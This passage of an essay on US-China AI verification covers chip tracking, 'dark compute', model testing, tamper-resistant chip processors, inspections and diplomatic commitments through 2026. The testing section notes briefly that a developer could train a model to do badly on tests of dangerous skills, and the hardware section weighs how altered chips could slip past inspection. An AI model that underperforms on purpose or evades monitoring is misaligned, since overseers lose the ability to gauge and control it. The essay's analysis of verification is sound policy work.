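Governments could also track AI chips from the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs bought most of their chips through traceable channels.

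Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect about a million to remain unexplained after more work. A million chips could fill ten hidden sites of 100,000 each, but the missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

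Smugglers and rental companies can hide who controls a chip. Chinese-made chips are a growing problem for counts based on sales records, because those records are in China. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips were doing, and Brundage doubts that outside signals alone would be enough to distinguish civilian from military work.

Brundage proposes accounting for computing power like money. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a country could document how it had used nearly all of its chips' capacity, leaving a small remainder of "dark compute". A country with a million chips that accounted for 95% of their time would leave the equivalent of 50,000 chips unexplained. Those could still train a strong model, so a rival would have to decide how much dark compute it could accept.

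### Testing the models

The chips a laboratory has show what it could build, and independent tests measure how capable its existing models are. But the developer chooses which models to submit, and it can withhold its best one or train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills.

Evidence can be much better when a company opens its records, as METR found during eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but METR still couldn't tell whether research had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Neither government is likely to give the other's testers such access. Brundage suggests smaller steps, including joint safety research, visits to laboratories and advance notice of major releases. Notice would have made Kimi K3 less of a shock, and Moonshot would have lost little by giving it, since the model was about to become public anyway.

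### Inspectors and self-reporting chips

Inspections under an agreement would provide more information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists visits to suspected sites, security cameras, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs, already does such design checks. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control the sites they know about, because they could cut the power if all else failed, but undeclared sites are a problem. Their analysis also doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

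Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would add a small processor to each AI chip to certify facts about the chip's work without exposing the model. Each country would suspect the other of building in a secret way around it. One solution is for each to supply its own processor and for the chip to lock if the two disagree. Inspectors would also take finished chips apart at random. If they examine one in every thousand, their chance of catching at least one altered chip is

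1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of altered chips. They would almost certainly catch a state that altered 10,000, catch one that altered 1,000 about 63% of the time, and catch one that altered 100 about 10% of the time. This makes the method good at exposing a large secret training run and poor at preventing the theft of a model, which might take only one altered chip. It also can't cover the millions of chips already in use without such a processor, so inspectors would have to track those in other ways.

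### Why states hide and exaggerate

Voluntary disclosure needs no treaty, but rivals have good reasons to distrust it. A government may exaggerate its strength to deter an enemy, as Khrushchev did with missiles, and companies exaggerate theirs to attract investors. A government may also hide its strength to avoid provoking sabotage or export controls, or to keep others from copying its methods. Even an honest list of data centers can help an attacker choose targets.

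Kreps describes openness as a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses while its rival hides may be worse off. Kreps expects democracies to be more willing to disclose and China to see an advantage in secrecy. But the pattern for AI models is closer to the reverse, since most Chinese developers publish their weights and the leading American companies don't.

Published model weights are convincing because a weaker laboratory couldn't fake them. They prove the minimum a country can do but don't reveal the maximum, which is what a rival fears. Karl Mueller warns that governments judge each other by actions more than words and that reputations change slowly. An American promise of restraint will do little to reassure Beijing while American companies race to build stronger models.

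### The arms control dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that a treaty could control AI itself. States can tolerate nuclear inspections because the industry is separate from most of the economy, so a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's other forces. AI is used throughout the economy, and its civilian and military uses look alike. The same drone software can survey crops or find soldiers. An inspector able to tell the difference would also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where states can easily hide military work behind civilian work and have little reason to let anyone check.

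One proposal is for governments to deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had, for practical reasons, put the missiles in underground silos and kept the rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. A "cartel" of leading states and AI companies could create a similar difference by requiring military AI to carry a digital watermark or run on distinctive hardware, and could deny military AI technology to countries that refused.

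However, a cheating state would leave the watermark off, and the watermark does not show how capable a model is. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their cartel can work only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage. Governments that fear a sudden breakthrough believe the advantage could be large and lasting, so the proposal suits a calmer rivalry than the one they think they are in.

The objection about secrets is strongest against rules on how states use AI. Checking the size of training runs requires much less information, which Aarne and Petrie's processors are meant to supply. If those processors work, the dead zone is smaller than Vaynman and Volpe suggest, but the checks would still miss hidden sites.

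### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival benefits for not racing. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return, and neither side needs perfect monitoring. Money would work less well, because the leader could stop paying once its rival had fallen too far behind to object. Shared knowledge keeps the trailing state strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal, which eases the commitment problem that Fearon described.

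If the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a state far behind poses too little threat for the leader to make concessions, while one close behind would rather try to win. Uncertainty can therefore prevent a deal if Washington thinks it is too far ahead to need one and Beijing thinks it is about to catch up.

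In September 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump rejected combining American and Chinese AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Chinese laboratories already learn a good deal from American models through distillation, without promising anything in return. The United States would have more to offer in a deal if its defenses against distillation worked.

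### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks have already corrected at least one false fear. Edelman writes in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that around 2020, defense officials in both countries were nearly convinced that the other country was putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons. In November 2024, after years of unofficial expert talks and some quiet diplomacy, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is keeping this commitment, but each gives up little by making it.

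The official channel was more fragile. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to restart the talks, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and he expected meetings within four to eight weeks. In July officials were still planning the first one for September, and China was asking for technical rather than political talks, Quartz (2026) reported.

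The clearest written commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The texts set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and promise a channel for reporting AI incidents. Fakti's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) notes that the announcement did not say which institutions would run the channel or what they would do in an emergency.

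The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump then told reporters that they would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what these would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

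| Meeting | In writing | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both sides: humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Chinese government: the two will hold talks on AI | Bessent: keep powerful models from non-state groups |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both sides: a dialogue and an incident channel | Trump: no "brakes" on AI and no joint work with China |
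| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chinese account: more cooperation on AI | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans involved in all military decisions that use AI |

Even a basic channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A prompt call could prevent that. But a government could also pass off a real attack as an accident, so the two sides would need to agree on what evidence the caller should provide.

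Brookings recommends starting with narrow technical problems, such as how each side tests models for particular dangers, and leaving red lines and limits on releases until there is more trust. This fits China's request for technical talks. Such talks wouldn't show either government who leads, because no one would have to reveal an unreleased model. Advance notice of major releases would be a modest addition to the talks, and each side could check the other's notices within weeks.
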